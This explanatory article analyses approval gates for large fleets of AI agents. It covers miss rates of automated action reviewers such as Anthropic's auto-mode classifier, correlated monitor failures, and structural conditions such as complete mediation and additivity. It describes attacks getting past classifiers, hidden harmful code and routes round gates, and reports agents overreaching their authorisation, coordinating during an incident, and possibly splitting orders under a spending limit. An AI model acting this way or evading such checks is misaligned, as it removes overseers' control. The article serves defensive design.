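The data on loosened rules is stronger evidence against approval prompts than against structural constraints in general. Prompts interrupt people many times a day, while a well-chosen sandbox rarely does. If people loosen rules mainly to avoid interruptions, they should have less reason to loosen a sandbox. But Anthropic's post gives no figure for how often they loosen one in practice.

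### One wrong rule

If the rule is wrong, every agent is free to make the same mistake, whereas a buyer who misjudges an order lets one bad order through. For a related reason, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise any mechanism that all users depend on.

Suppose two companies each receive 100 bad orders. In one, separate reviewers each have a 10% chance of missing the order they check. In the other, a single rule decides all 100 orders, and there is a 10% chance that it wrongly lets them all through.

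| | 100 independent reviews | One shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad orders approved | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that none gets through | 0.003% | 90% |
| Chance that more than 20 get through | 0.08% | 10% |
| Chance that all 100 get through | Practically zero | 10% |

The averages are the same, so which company is better off depends on how the harm adds up. If each bad order costs a few hundred dollars and the company can absorb any number of them, the two are equally well off. If 100 bad orders at once would bankrupt the company, the shared rule is much more dangerous. But if a single failure is a disaster, as when an agent publishes a secret, the shared rule is far better, because it gives a 90% chance of no failures, whereas 100 separate reviewers will almost certainly let at least one through. The objection therefore does not always favour human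 reviewers, though it is usually made as if it did.

The comparison also flatters the reviewers by making them independent. Real reviewers look at the same screen, have the same training and grow used to the same harmless requests, so they tend to miss the same things. If the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is *c*, then:

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 + 99*c*))

With *c* = 0, this gives the 3 in the table, and with *c* = 1 it gives the 30 of the shared rule. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 3 to about 10. A department of similar buyers is therefore more like a single rule than it looks.

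How long the error lasts also matters. The department's 500 agents place 1,000 orders an hour. If 1% are bad and the rule lets them all through, ten bad orders go out every hour until somebody notices. A single correction then fixes the rule for every agent, whereas retraining one buyer does nothing for the others. But the error may go unnoticed for a while, because nobody complains when a rule wrongly allows an order.

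Companies can reduce the risk by requiring two different checks. Saltzer and Schroeder call this *separation of privilege* and compare it to the two keys of a safe-deposit box. If a supplier list and a price limit each have a 10% chance of missing the problem, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 1%. The faults may well be related if the same person wrote both rules from the same mistaken idea of how suppliers cheat.

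A company can also try each change on a few agents first. Five agents place about 80 orders in an eight-hour day, so a faulty rule would let through roughly one bad order instead of the 80 it would allow across the whole department. But one bad order is easy to miss, so someone would have to check the trial orders by hand.

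## Automated reviewers in place of people

When a rule can't decide whether to allow an order, a company can have a second model judge it instead of a buyer. In August 2026, Anthropic made this arrangement, which it calls *auto mode*, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. *Choose a permission mode*, the product's documentation, explains that "a second model, the classifier, reviews actions instead of you". OpenAI had released a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, in April.

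### What kind of safeguard it is

An automated reviewer isn't an attentional control, because it doesn't tire and doesn't depend on a person noticing anything. But only the hold it places on an action is structural, because the reviewer can still misjudge a bad request and let it through.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the Codex reviewer, describes the reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent still works in a sandbox with fixed limits, and the reviewer decides only whether an action may go outside them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that the design "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Unlike a rule based only on commands, a model can consider whether the user asked for a deletion. But the reviewer has an error rate, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems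 of this kind ever to provide a guarantee.

### How Anthropic's reviewer works

Anthropic described the design in March 2026. An action goes through up to six steps:

1. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading and searching files, along with anything that the user's own narrow rules permit.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
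3. Everything else, including shell commands and network requests, goes to a fast filter. The classifier answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the answer is still no, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer way.
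6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If the agent is running from a script with nobody to ask, the program ends.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as mass deletion, disabling logs and sending internal data outside. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block such a deletion because the job could belong to someone else.

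Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and it removes the results of tool calls because hostile text usually enters through them. In Anthropic's tests, leaving both in made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Removing the user's messages as well produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

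### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on its own employees' sessions and on artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look works like the buyer's higher threshold of suspicion. It removes most of the needless refusals and lets more bad actions through.

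The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

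In August, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, who had refused 13.6%. The classifier's rate stayed the same however long the session had lasted. The comparison favours the classifier in that it was told what to look for and the testers weren't. Anthropic also gives no rate of needless refusals for this study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March suggests that the classifier doesn't block everything, but Anthropic has revised the classifier since.

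The study also suggests that the testers would have added little as a second check. The classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Perhaps some commands looked harmless to both. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, which hardly justifies the interruptions, though a specialist who knew the project might well have caught more.

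Anthropic's other comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

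This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and people working on sensitive systems may prefer to approve actions by hand, which would make manual approval look worse. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so a mode in which the safety systems flag more harmless sessions will look safer. The grading model also had to determine what the user had asked for, which the classifier tends to get wrong. If the grading model also counts too many actions as requested, it will miss some of the harm that the classifier allowed.

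Anthropic also commissioned two adversarial tests. Apollo Research's synthetic attacks got past the classifier 12% of the time before improvements and 7% after, and none of Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts succeeded against auto mode. Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about such attacks, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that attacks in an independent test later in August succeeded in most of a very small number of runs.

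### Independent checks

Outside researchers have found much higher miss rates on harder tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. More than a third of the 253 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project, which the second step lets through. This is a failure of complete mediation, since an agent can often edit a file to do the same thing it could do by running a command.

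Even among the 160 actions the classifier saw, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say the result reflects a different workload from Anthropic's and doesn't contradict the 17%. Their requests focus on the classifier's weakest point, which is judging what the user has authorised. It is unclear how often ordinary users write such requests, but "clean up old branches" is not an unusual instruction.

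Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a reviewer that sees only a command may not be able to tell whether it is safe, however good its judgement. The command `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project defines what it does, and in another project it might delete the source code. In their tests, auto mode left harm in 14.8% of ordinary hazardous tasks, against 19.7% for an agent with no approval step. When the harmful code was hidden inside a tool that the command ran, the figures rose to 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. Wu and colleagues used other companies' models as both the agent and the classifier, so the results are stronger evidence about auto mode's design than about Anthropic's own model.

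Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated environment and shows the reviewing model what changed. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the earlier state. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, harm from the hidden code fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The reviewer had lacked information, which is also a common reason human review fails. But Caper can't take back an email or a payment, so it would help a coding agent more than a purchasing agent.

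In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what safeguards would allow if an agent asked. They took 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, proposed actions that the tasks did not need, such as paying an unknown account while updating the rent, and weighted each action by the harm it could do. Auto mode allowed 30% of this weighted total. Four other defences allowed between 8% and 13%, and a list of the tools each task needs, with no limit on how the agent uses them, allowed 36%.

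Auto mode was also the least obstructive of the five defences, refusing at most 2.5% of the legitimate actions in this test, while the others refused at least 5%. But Progent, which writes a list of permitted tools and arguments for each task, showed that a defence can block most unneeded access without reducing the number of completed tasks. It allowed only 10% of that access. The comparison isn't exact because the agent didn't always propose the action that the researchers wanted to test, so auto mode was tested on fewer actions than the other defences.

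### Misses grow with the number of agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, which together attempt 50 dangerous actions a day. Both figures are invented. The expected number that get through is:

expected misses = number of agents × dangerous actions per agent × miss rate

| Miss rate | Where it comes from | Misses a day, 1,000 agents | Misses a day, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86.4% | People in Anthropic's study | 43 | 432 |
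| 11% | The classifier on the same commands | 5.5 | 55 |
| 17% | The classifier on real overreach in March | 8.5 | 85 |
| 81% | Auto mode on ambiguous requests | 40.5 | 405 |

On the study's commands, the classifier lets through about an eighth as many dangerous actions as people do. A company that replaces its human reviewers with the classifier and grows from 1,000 agents to 8,000 would therefore miss about as many dangerous actions as before. To keep misses at 5.5 a day with 10,000 agents, it would need a classifier with a miss rate of 1.1%. The last row shows the risk of relying on any single rate, because a company whose agents mostly get vague instructions might gain very little from the switch.

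The number of refusals grows too. If the 1,000 agents take 100,000 actions a day, a 0.4% error rate means about 400 needless refusals and roughly 45 justified ones. Most needless refusals only make the agent try again, which is why Anthropic lets it continue. But trying again also gives a dangerous action another chance to get through. If an agent tries three dangerous commands in a row and the classifier has an independent 11% chance of missing each one, there is a 30% chance that at least one gets through before the third refusal stops the agent. The chance is lower if the classifier recognises the attempts as versions of the same thing.

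Fixed limits can reduce the number of dangerous actions that reach the reviewer. If a read-only key stops 40 of the 50, the classifier judges the other ten and misses about one a day. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, combine the two methods, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. They forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, and the classifier decides the rest. Such rules block a matching command in every mode. Anthropic has also added *hard denies*, categories such as sending secrets outside that the classifier is never supposed to approve, but the classifier still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category.

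OpenAI relies more heavily on fixed limits. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from its internal use, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven, and the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three, or 240 times as many. With the same reduction, one buyer could handle 3,600 purchasing agents instead of 15. Reviewing time would no longer limit how many agents the department could run, but mistakes still might, because Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach, and harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

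### The dispute over models that oversee models

Supporters of automated review point out that the classifier's block rate stayed flat over long sessions, while people's refusals fell. Trębacz and colleagues also found that more powerful models are better at recognising both risks and what the user intended. The value of automated review also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who bypass all permissions but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action by hand. The testers' results suggest that few people are that careful, though many who believe they are may be reluctant to switch.

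Critics argue that the reviewer may share the agent's mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models had more closely related errors. This is only indirect evidence about approvals, because a reviewer can be wrong about a dangerous action only by approving it. The more relevant measure is how often two models are wrong about the same actions.

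Correlated errors could make a second reviewer much less useful. Suppose two models each miss 11% of the 50 dangerous actions a day, and the company blocks an action if either model objects. If their errors are unrelated, about 0.6 dangerous actions get through each day. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, about 3 get through, and if their errors are identical, 5.5 do, the same number as with one model.

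Using a different company's model may not be enough to make errors independent, because the reviewers often read the same material. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) gives the example of three strong models that all read the same invoice email to judge whether to pay the invoice. A convincing forgery could fool all three. In the published designs the paper reviewed, each monitor sees everything the agent did and read, and often its reasoning too.

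Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and tool results from the classifier, which is a reasonable answer to part of this objection but leaves the classifier with less information, as the hidden-code tests showed. Giving the reviewer facts that the agent didn't write seems more promising. Caper does this by recording what a command changes, and Anthropic now tells the classifier whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. A purchasing department could similarly give the reviewer the supplier's details from its own records instead of from the email. None of this would reliably catch an agent that deliberately hid its intentions, and Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer isn't meant to protect against one.

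Critics also ask who answers for the reviewer's decisions. If a buyer approves a bad order, the company can ask the buyer why and hold them responsible. A classifier can produce a reason for its verdict, but nobody can discipline or sue it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, call the wider problem a "legal attribution gap". They argue that a company's own controls can limit what an agent reaches without settling under whose authority it acts or who is liable for harm. They have a stake in the gap being serious because they propose a legal registry for agents to fix it, but lowering the classifier's error rate would not close it.

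Several parties make the human decisions behind an automated approval. Anthropic writes the classifier's fixed instructions, an administrator may set the default mode and add rules, and the user gives the task. Many users may never have decided to hand over approval, since recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so users have to recognise those changes and switch modes before the agent makes them.

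## When one approval gate over many agents is one problem

An organisation that puts all its agents behind the same gate, whether a supplier list, a sandbox or a classifier, has one mechanism to build and one place to change the rules. The third claim is stronger. It holds that the organisation also has only one thing to analyse, so a gate good enough for one purchasing agent is good enough for five hundred.

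### What one analysis has to cover

The claim makes sense only for a stated assurance. The purchasing department might want to be sure of two things:

- No order goes to a supplier outside the approved list.
- The company never has more than $50,000 on order with one supplier.

If the gate checks every order against the list, the first assurance holds for any number of agents, because a group of orders can break the list rule only if at least one of them breaks it. The second assurance can fail even when each order looks fine on its own.

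A set of agents is therefore a single governance problem for a particular assurance if one analysis of the gate shows that the assurance holds for everything *N* agents do together, and if that analysis stays valid as *N* grows. More agents may need more computers and longer logs, but not more analysis. The same 500 agents can be one problem for the supplier list and many for spending. A classifier fits the definition only partly, because the number of bad actions it misses grows with *N*.

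The rule also needs one authority to enforce it, which the department has because a single company controls every agent. Five more conditions come from the company's own reasoning. Suppose it tests the gate in January with a few agents and concludes in June that 500 agents are safe. That conclusion rests on five assumptions:

1. Every relevant action passed the gate (*complete mediation*).
2. Every action was of a kind that the rule was written for (*uniformity*).
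3. The people behind the gate could properly judge what it sent them (*bounded load*).
4. The rule and the agents changed no faster than the company could check the gate again (*stability*).
5. Actions that are harmless one by one are harmless together (*additivity*).

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. If one fails, the gate can work exactly as designed while the conclusion is false.

### A route round the gate

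The department has complete mediation if the ordering system is the only way to buy anything. It loses complete mediation when somebody gives one agent a company card to renew a software subscription. Purchases on the card never reach the gate, so the gate's log still shows nothing wrong.

This condition gets harder to meet as agents multiply. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of acting through a route that nobody closed. With one agent, the company can probably ignore this risk. With 500, the chance that at least one does so in a given month is 39%.

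That calculation treats the agents as independent, which they may not be. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), roughly 700 agents coordinated to pursue goals they could not have achieved alone.

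*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the gate and could skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the gate. Only enforced compliance supports a guarantee, and it rests on an assumption about the agent's environment that the gate cannot verify. An agent that can write and run code might reach a tool without going through the gate. It might also put twenty actions into one script, which the gate receives as a single request to run a program. The paper suggests a sandbox that submits each operation in the script to the gate separately, but describes connecting the sandbox to the gate as an unsolved engineering problem.

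Two of the three authors work at Kyvvu, which is developing a gate of this kind. In the version they describe, agents call the gate before each step. By their own distinction, compliance is enforced only if no part of the software around the agent can skip that call.

The position of the gate matters too. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) proposes a shared gate after an agent has planned an action but before the action changes anything. Agents from different makers may plan very differently, but in the purchasing department they all have to use the same ordering system, so a gate at that system has fewer routes to cover than one built into each agent.

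### Agents the rule was not written for

Suppose the department's gate passes any purchase under $10,000. Five hundred copies of the glove-buying agent meet the uniformity condition, since the rule's author had one-off purchases of supplies in mind. Then the company adds an agent that rents equipment. The new agent leases a forklift for $9,500 a month for three years, which commits the company to paying $342,000. The gate passes the order because the monthly payment is under $10,000.

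Uniformity concerns the actions, so the agents don't have to be alike, and there are good reasons to prefer that they aren't. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that two agents with the same autonomy and the same potential for damage are materially safer if they run on different base models. Reid and colleagues list a shared model, training history or prompt as a risk factor because agents that share one also share its blind spots. Ideally, a company would get similar orders from different agents. But the easiest way to get similar orders is to copy one agent 500 times, and any flaw in that agent appears in every copy.

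Before the company can repair a breach of uniformity, it has to know which agents it is running. The financial stability paper proposes a register that sorts agents by their autonomy, the damage they could do, whether that damage could be undone, and the models, prompts, tools and credentials they share. The gate can then refuse any kind of order that an agent is not registered to place. It would refuse the forklift lease until somebody wrote a rule for leases based on the whole commitment. The department would then have two problems to analyse, purchases and leases, which is still far fewer than one per agent.

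### More escalations than the buyer can judge

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common form of approval gate. The gate first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them, and sends whatever is left to a person. The same rules can serve any number of agents, but the person has more actions to review as agents are added.

With one order in ten escalated, a single buyer can handle about 150 agents. Five hundred agents send 100 orders an hour, of which the buyer can judge 30. What happens to the other 70 determines what the gate is worth:

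- The buyer can hurry through them, and the gate approves orders that nobody has properly judged.
- They can wait, and the queue grows until something else gives way.
- The gate can refuse them, which means that 7% of all the department's orders fail for lack of a reviewer.

Only refusal preserves the assurance for every *N*. Managers will also find it the hardest choice to accept, because most of the refused orders would have been fine. The company can instead hire buyers or find rules for more of the cases, but it has to do this again each time the number of agents grows, so the gate alone no longer provides the assurance.

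### Checks that go out of date

The department meets the stability condition if its supplier list changes once a month and a new list takes two days to test. It fails it if the agents' model changes every week and testing takes ten days, because the company no longer runs the tested agents by the time the test finishes.

Kaptein and colleagues suggest a way to detect changes to an agent. When the company registers an agent, the gate stores a *hash*, a short code calculated from the agent's definition. The gate recalculates the hash at the start of each task. If someone has altered the prompt or added a tool, the two hashes differ and the company has to register the agent again. But the hash covers only what the definition contains, so it may stay the same if a supplier updates a model without changing its name. Gradual changes in an agent's behaviour can also go undetected, because each step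 may look normal.

The financial stability paper treats a new version of a shared model as a reason to revalidate the whole fleet. One test covers every copy, which is efficient, but all 500 agents also lose their validated status on the same day.

How much the company has to recheck after changing models depends on the kind of gate. A supplier list rejects unlisted names whatever the model outputs, so that rule needs no new analysis. The effect of the $10,000 limit depends more on how the model behaves. When the gate refuses a $27,000 order, the old model may have reported the refusal to the buyer, while the new one might submit three orders of $9,000. It could do this without planning to evade the limit, since an error message that states the limit could be enough to prompt it. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents don't plan their way around thresholds, which they thought reasonable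 for the agents of early 2026 but also called fragile.

Changes to the rule are easier to control because the company decides when to make them. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule first in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. The company then learns how many good orders the rule would block before it blocks any. If every change waits for its check to finish, the gate never runs an unchecked rule, but the company can make only as many changes as it can test.

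### $9,000 purchases that add up to $900,000

Unlike the supplier list, the spending limit does not automatically satisfy additivity. Suppose 100 agents each buy $9,000 of goods from the same supplier. The gate correctly passes every order, and the company has spent $900,000 with one firm. If that firm takes the money and goes bankrupt, the company loses 90 times the $10,000 that the rule seemed to put at risk.

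The rule had this weakness from the start, since one agent could spend the same amount by placing 100 orders. But at the limit of four orders an hour, that would take a full day, while 100 agents can place 100 orders at once.

They may well do so if something affects them all, such as a price cut that makes one supplier the cheapest for everybody. The financial stability paper calls it the decisive error to set a fleet's overall limit as if the agents were independent. Suppose, for example, that each of the 100 agents has a 1% chance per day of placing a mistaken $9,000 order. If the mistakes are unrelated, more than five occur on about one day in 1,900, so a reserve of $50,000 is nearly always enough. If they all come from one cause, there are none on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day all 100 agents make the mistake and the company loses $900,000.

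The obvious fix is a shared cap, where the gate keeps a running total for each supplier and refuses any order that would take the total above $50,000. Blycha and colleagues propose caps like this for a whole collection of agents, arguing that no instrument for a single agent measures what the collection does. They have not tested the idea yet, and suggest using simulations to compare it with other arrangements.

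| Agents that each request $9,000 | Total with only the $10,000 limit | Total with the shared cap | Share of requests that pass the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $9,000 | 100% |
| 5 | $45,000 | $45,000 | 100% |
| 100 | $900,000 | $45,000 | 5% |
| 500 | $4,500,000 | $45,000 | 1% |

With the cap, the assurance again holds for any number of agents without further analysis. Service gets worse as *N* grows, because the cap allows only five purchases whether 100 agents ask or 500.

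The cap also has to hold when orders arrive at the same time. Suppose the gate has approved four orders, so $14,000 remains, and two more $9,000 orders arrive at once. If the gate looks up the total for both before it records either, both pass and the company has spent $54,000. If all 100 orders arrive together and the gate looks up a total of zero for each, it approves them all. The gate therefore has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, which means handling orders one at a time.

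Real systems do not always do this. Kyvvu's gate updates its shared record with a short delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the gate may therefore miss violations when many agents act at once. They think the delay is acceptable for most rules, but it probably isn't for a spending cap that 100 agents may hit in the same second.

### Who goes first

Before the company introduced the cap, the gate could handle each order separately. Now every approval uses up money that another agent has also requested. Five orders will pass and 95 will fail, but neither the $10,000 limit nor the $50,000 cap determines which.

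Kaptein and colleagues' framework has the same gap. It gives an organisation a budget for expected rule violations across all its agents, but doesn't specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. They mention the value of the task, the agent's risk class and the order of arrival as possible criteria, and leave the choice to the organisation.

If nobody chooses, the result is first come, first served. Fernandez (2026) argues in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems* that this is a matter of governance and not just of scheduling. In his example, two agents each have the same number of acceptable requests. The first submits all of its requests one moment before the second and gets everything, while the second gets nothing, even though the gate has made no wrong decision. The example as written seems to contain a slip, because it gives each agent its own allowance,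 which would let the second agent's requests pass too. It works if the two agents share one allowance, as they do under the $50,000 cap. In the purchasing department, the agents that ran on the fastest server or retried most often would get their requests approved.

If the gate instead takes the agents in turn, a department with more agents gets more of the money. In one of Fernandez's simulations, one party ran eight of the twelve agents and received two-thirds of the approvals, although an equal division among the parties would have given it one-third. Computer scientists call creating extra identities to gain influence a *Sybil attack*. Inside a company, a manager might do this without intending an attack, after noticing that a second agent doubles the stockroom's chances.

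A quota for each party, however many agents it had, held that party to one-third in every run. Fernandez argues that a gate can't achieve this without knowing who controls each agent. That part of the argument is convincing, because such a gate would treat eight agents from one department the same as eight agents from eight departments. The gate needs a register of owners and has to add up approvals across each owner's agents, so it can no longer treat each agent separately.

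Quotas can leave much of the cap unspent. If five departments share the $50,000 equally, each gets $10,000, which is enough for one $9,000 order, and all five orders pass. With three departments, each gets about $16,700, which is still enough for only one order, so three orders pass and $23,000 is left unspent. With ten departments, each gets $5,000, so the gate rejects every order and the whole $50,000 is left unspent.

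Dividing the money equally may also be the wrong aim, since a company usually cares more about which stockroom will run out first. The gate could rank orders by how many days of stock remain, provided it gets that figure from the stock records and not from the agents, which might all mark their requests as urgent. Starting a second agent for the same stockroom would then bring no advantage. The gate would still need to identify which stockroom each order was for.

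The buyer's time has to be allocated, just as the money does. If agents escalate 100 orders an hour and the buyer can review only 30, a rule has to determine which 30 the buyer sees. An agent that resubmits refused orders will crowd out the others unless the rule prevents it.

#### How much the irreducibility theorem proves

Fernandez's main claim covers more than allocation. He describes four layers of control: one decides each request in an indivisible step, one tracks each agent's history, one watches for changes in behaviour, and one allocates access between agents. His theorem is that no design with fewer than four layers can provide four corresponding guarantees when each layer has limited memory and sees only summaries from the others. If that were true of every possible design, a company could never govern its agents with a single simple gate.

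The proof removes each of the paper's four layers in turn and shows that a guarantee fails each time. But the paper partly defines the guarantees by what the layers do. Fairness, for example, means fairness through the kind of per-owner scheduling that the allocation layer performs. The proof therefore shows only that each layer in this design does a job the others don't. A different design, such as one gate with a shared record of owners, totals and histories, might do all four jobs.

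The simulations, which ran 20 trials of each combination of layers, support part of the claim. Without the allocation layer, fairness failed in every trial. But without the layer that makes each decision indivisible, the system still met three guarantees in every trial and the remaining one in 95%. Fernandez replies that this layer protects against someone who exploits the moment between a check and the action it permits. The two orders that arrived together under the cap show that such moments matter, but this is an argument for including the layer rather than experimental evidence.

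The paper is a single-author preprint that names no journal or conference and builds largely on the author's own earlier work. It also contains arithmetic errors that a referee would probably have caught, such as giving 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 as 0.70. It is more useful as a clear statement of the allocation problem than as a proof of what every system of governance must contain.

### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

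Parts that are each safe can form an unsafe whole even when there is no total to exceed, as there was with the $900,000. Computer security researchers encountered this in the 1980s, when they hoped to build secure networks by connecting machines that had each been shown to be secure. The computer scientist Daryl McCullough found a counterexample, which goes roughly as follows.

A machine with a public screen receives secret messages and sends secret messages of its own at random moments. At some point it displays on the screen whether the total number of secret messages sent and received so far is odd or even. This reveals nothing about the messages it received, because the random ones could have made the total odd or even in any case.

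Suppose two such machines send their outgoing secret messages to each other and stop counting at the same moment. Only the first machine also receives secret messages from outside. Each machine counts every message between them once, so only the outside messages can make their counts differ. If one screen shows "odd" and the other "even", anyone who can see both knows that an odd number of secret messages came in from outside. The pair therefore leaks a fact about its secret traffic, even though neither machine leaks anything by itself.

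The earlier point that several monitors can enforce all their policies at once is about adding rules to one sequence of actions. McCullough's example doesn't contradict it, because the example joins several sequences under the same rule, and a rule that holds for each sequence may fail for the combination.

A practical test for additivity is whether a set of actions can break the requirement when no single action in it does. This can't happen with "no unlisted suppliers", so identical gates on 500 separate agents would work as well as one shared gate. It can happen with "no more than $50,000 per supplier", because several orders under the limit can add up to more than $50,000. Separate monitors for each agent can't enforce that rule because none of them has the total, but a single gate that tracks the combined sequence of orders can. The best argument for having one gate is therefore that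 it can keep one memory across all the agents, which copying the same rule into each agent does not provide.

Shared memory can help with secrecy too. A bank may have to prevent information from passing between its advisers and its traders. Kaptein and colleagues describe how an agent on one side might get an answer from an agent on the other and then hold information from both. Each agent would have stayed within its own permissions, so the problem doesn't show up in any single agent's history. Their gate records which kinds of data each agent has accessed, and blocks an agent that has accessed one side's data from actions that involve the other side. This works only for data that somebody has labelled.

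*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes agents that decide on loans. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but the bank has thinner records on one of them. Each agent estimates an applicant's creditworthiness and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for the group with thinner records. A check on each agent confirms that applicants with the same score after this subtraction get the same decision. Every agent passes the check, but the group with thinner records still gets fewer loans.

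To illustrate the size of the gap with invented figures, suppose the estimates follow the same bell curve in both groups and an agent approves anyone whose final score is at least the average estimate. If it subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from each estimate in one group and 0.8 from each in the other, it approves 42% of the first group and 21% of the second.

But a single agent would produce the same gap. The check failed because it measured consistency, while the bank cared about approval rates. The paper calls the result deliberately modest. It shows that passing a local check need not satisfy a collective limit, but it isn't evidence that adding agents creates new harm. The paper also lists other ways local controls can fail when combined, and some of these do depend on having several agents. For example, permissions that are valid separately can combine into an unauthorised chain of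 actions.

### What each breach costs

The third claim is a matter of degree, so it can hold even if no real organisation meets all five conditions. Agents change every few weeks, someone always keeps a spare credential, and few companies know every kind of task their agents perform. Breaching each condition causes a different problem, but a company can repair most breaches and still have one gate.

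| Condition | What a breach costs | Repair | What remains to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | No assurance for actions on the other route, and no record of them at the gate | Remove the other credentials | Any route that has to stay |
| Uniformity | No assurance for the unusual actions | Refuse kinds of action that have no rule | One rule for each kind |
| Bounded load | Delays, or approvals without proper judgement | Refuse whatever exceeds review capacity | Which escalations come first |
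| Stability | No assurance until the next check | Hold each change until it passes | Each change |
| Additivity | Possible harm that grows with the number of agents | Keep a shared total | Who goes first |

A breach of complete mediation is the most dangerous of these because it doesn't show up in the gate's own records. The log shows an unusual order or a long queue but not a purchase on a company card, so the company needs a second source to find it. The financial stability paper recommends comparing a total added up from individual agents with an independent estimate for the whole, since a difference between them points to a missing channel. In the purchasing department, the second source is the suppliers' invoices. If the gate passed $400,000 of orders last month and suppliers billed $430,000 for them, at least $30,000 needs explaining.

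This comparison reveals the problem only after the money is spent. For harm that nobody can undo, the same paper requires a barrier that prevents the action and considers later detection insufficient. A company might accept a monthly check on orders it can cancel, but it should not rely on one for payments it can't recover.

The other breaches mostly divide the problem into a few smaller ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that it takes 40 hours to analyse the rule for one kind of agent and another 40 to check how two kinds affect each other. Five hundred agents of four kinds need four analyses and six comparisons, which take 400 hours. Analysing all 500 agents separately would take 20,000 hours, even before any comparisons. The company has ten problems instead of several hundred, and the number stays the same when it starts another hundred agents of the same kinds.

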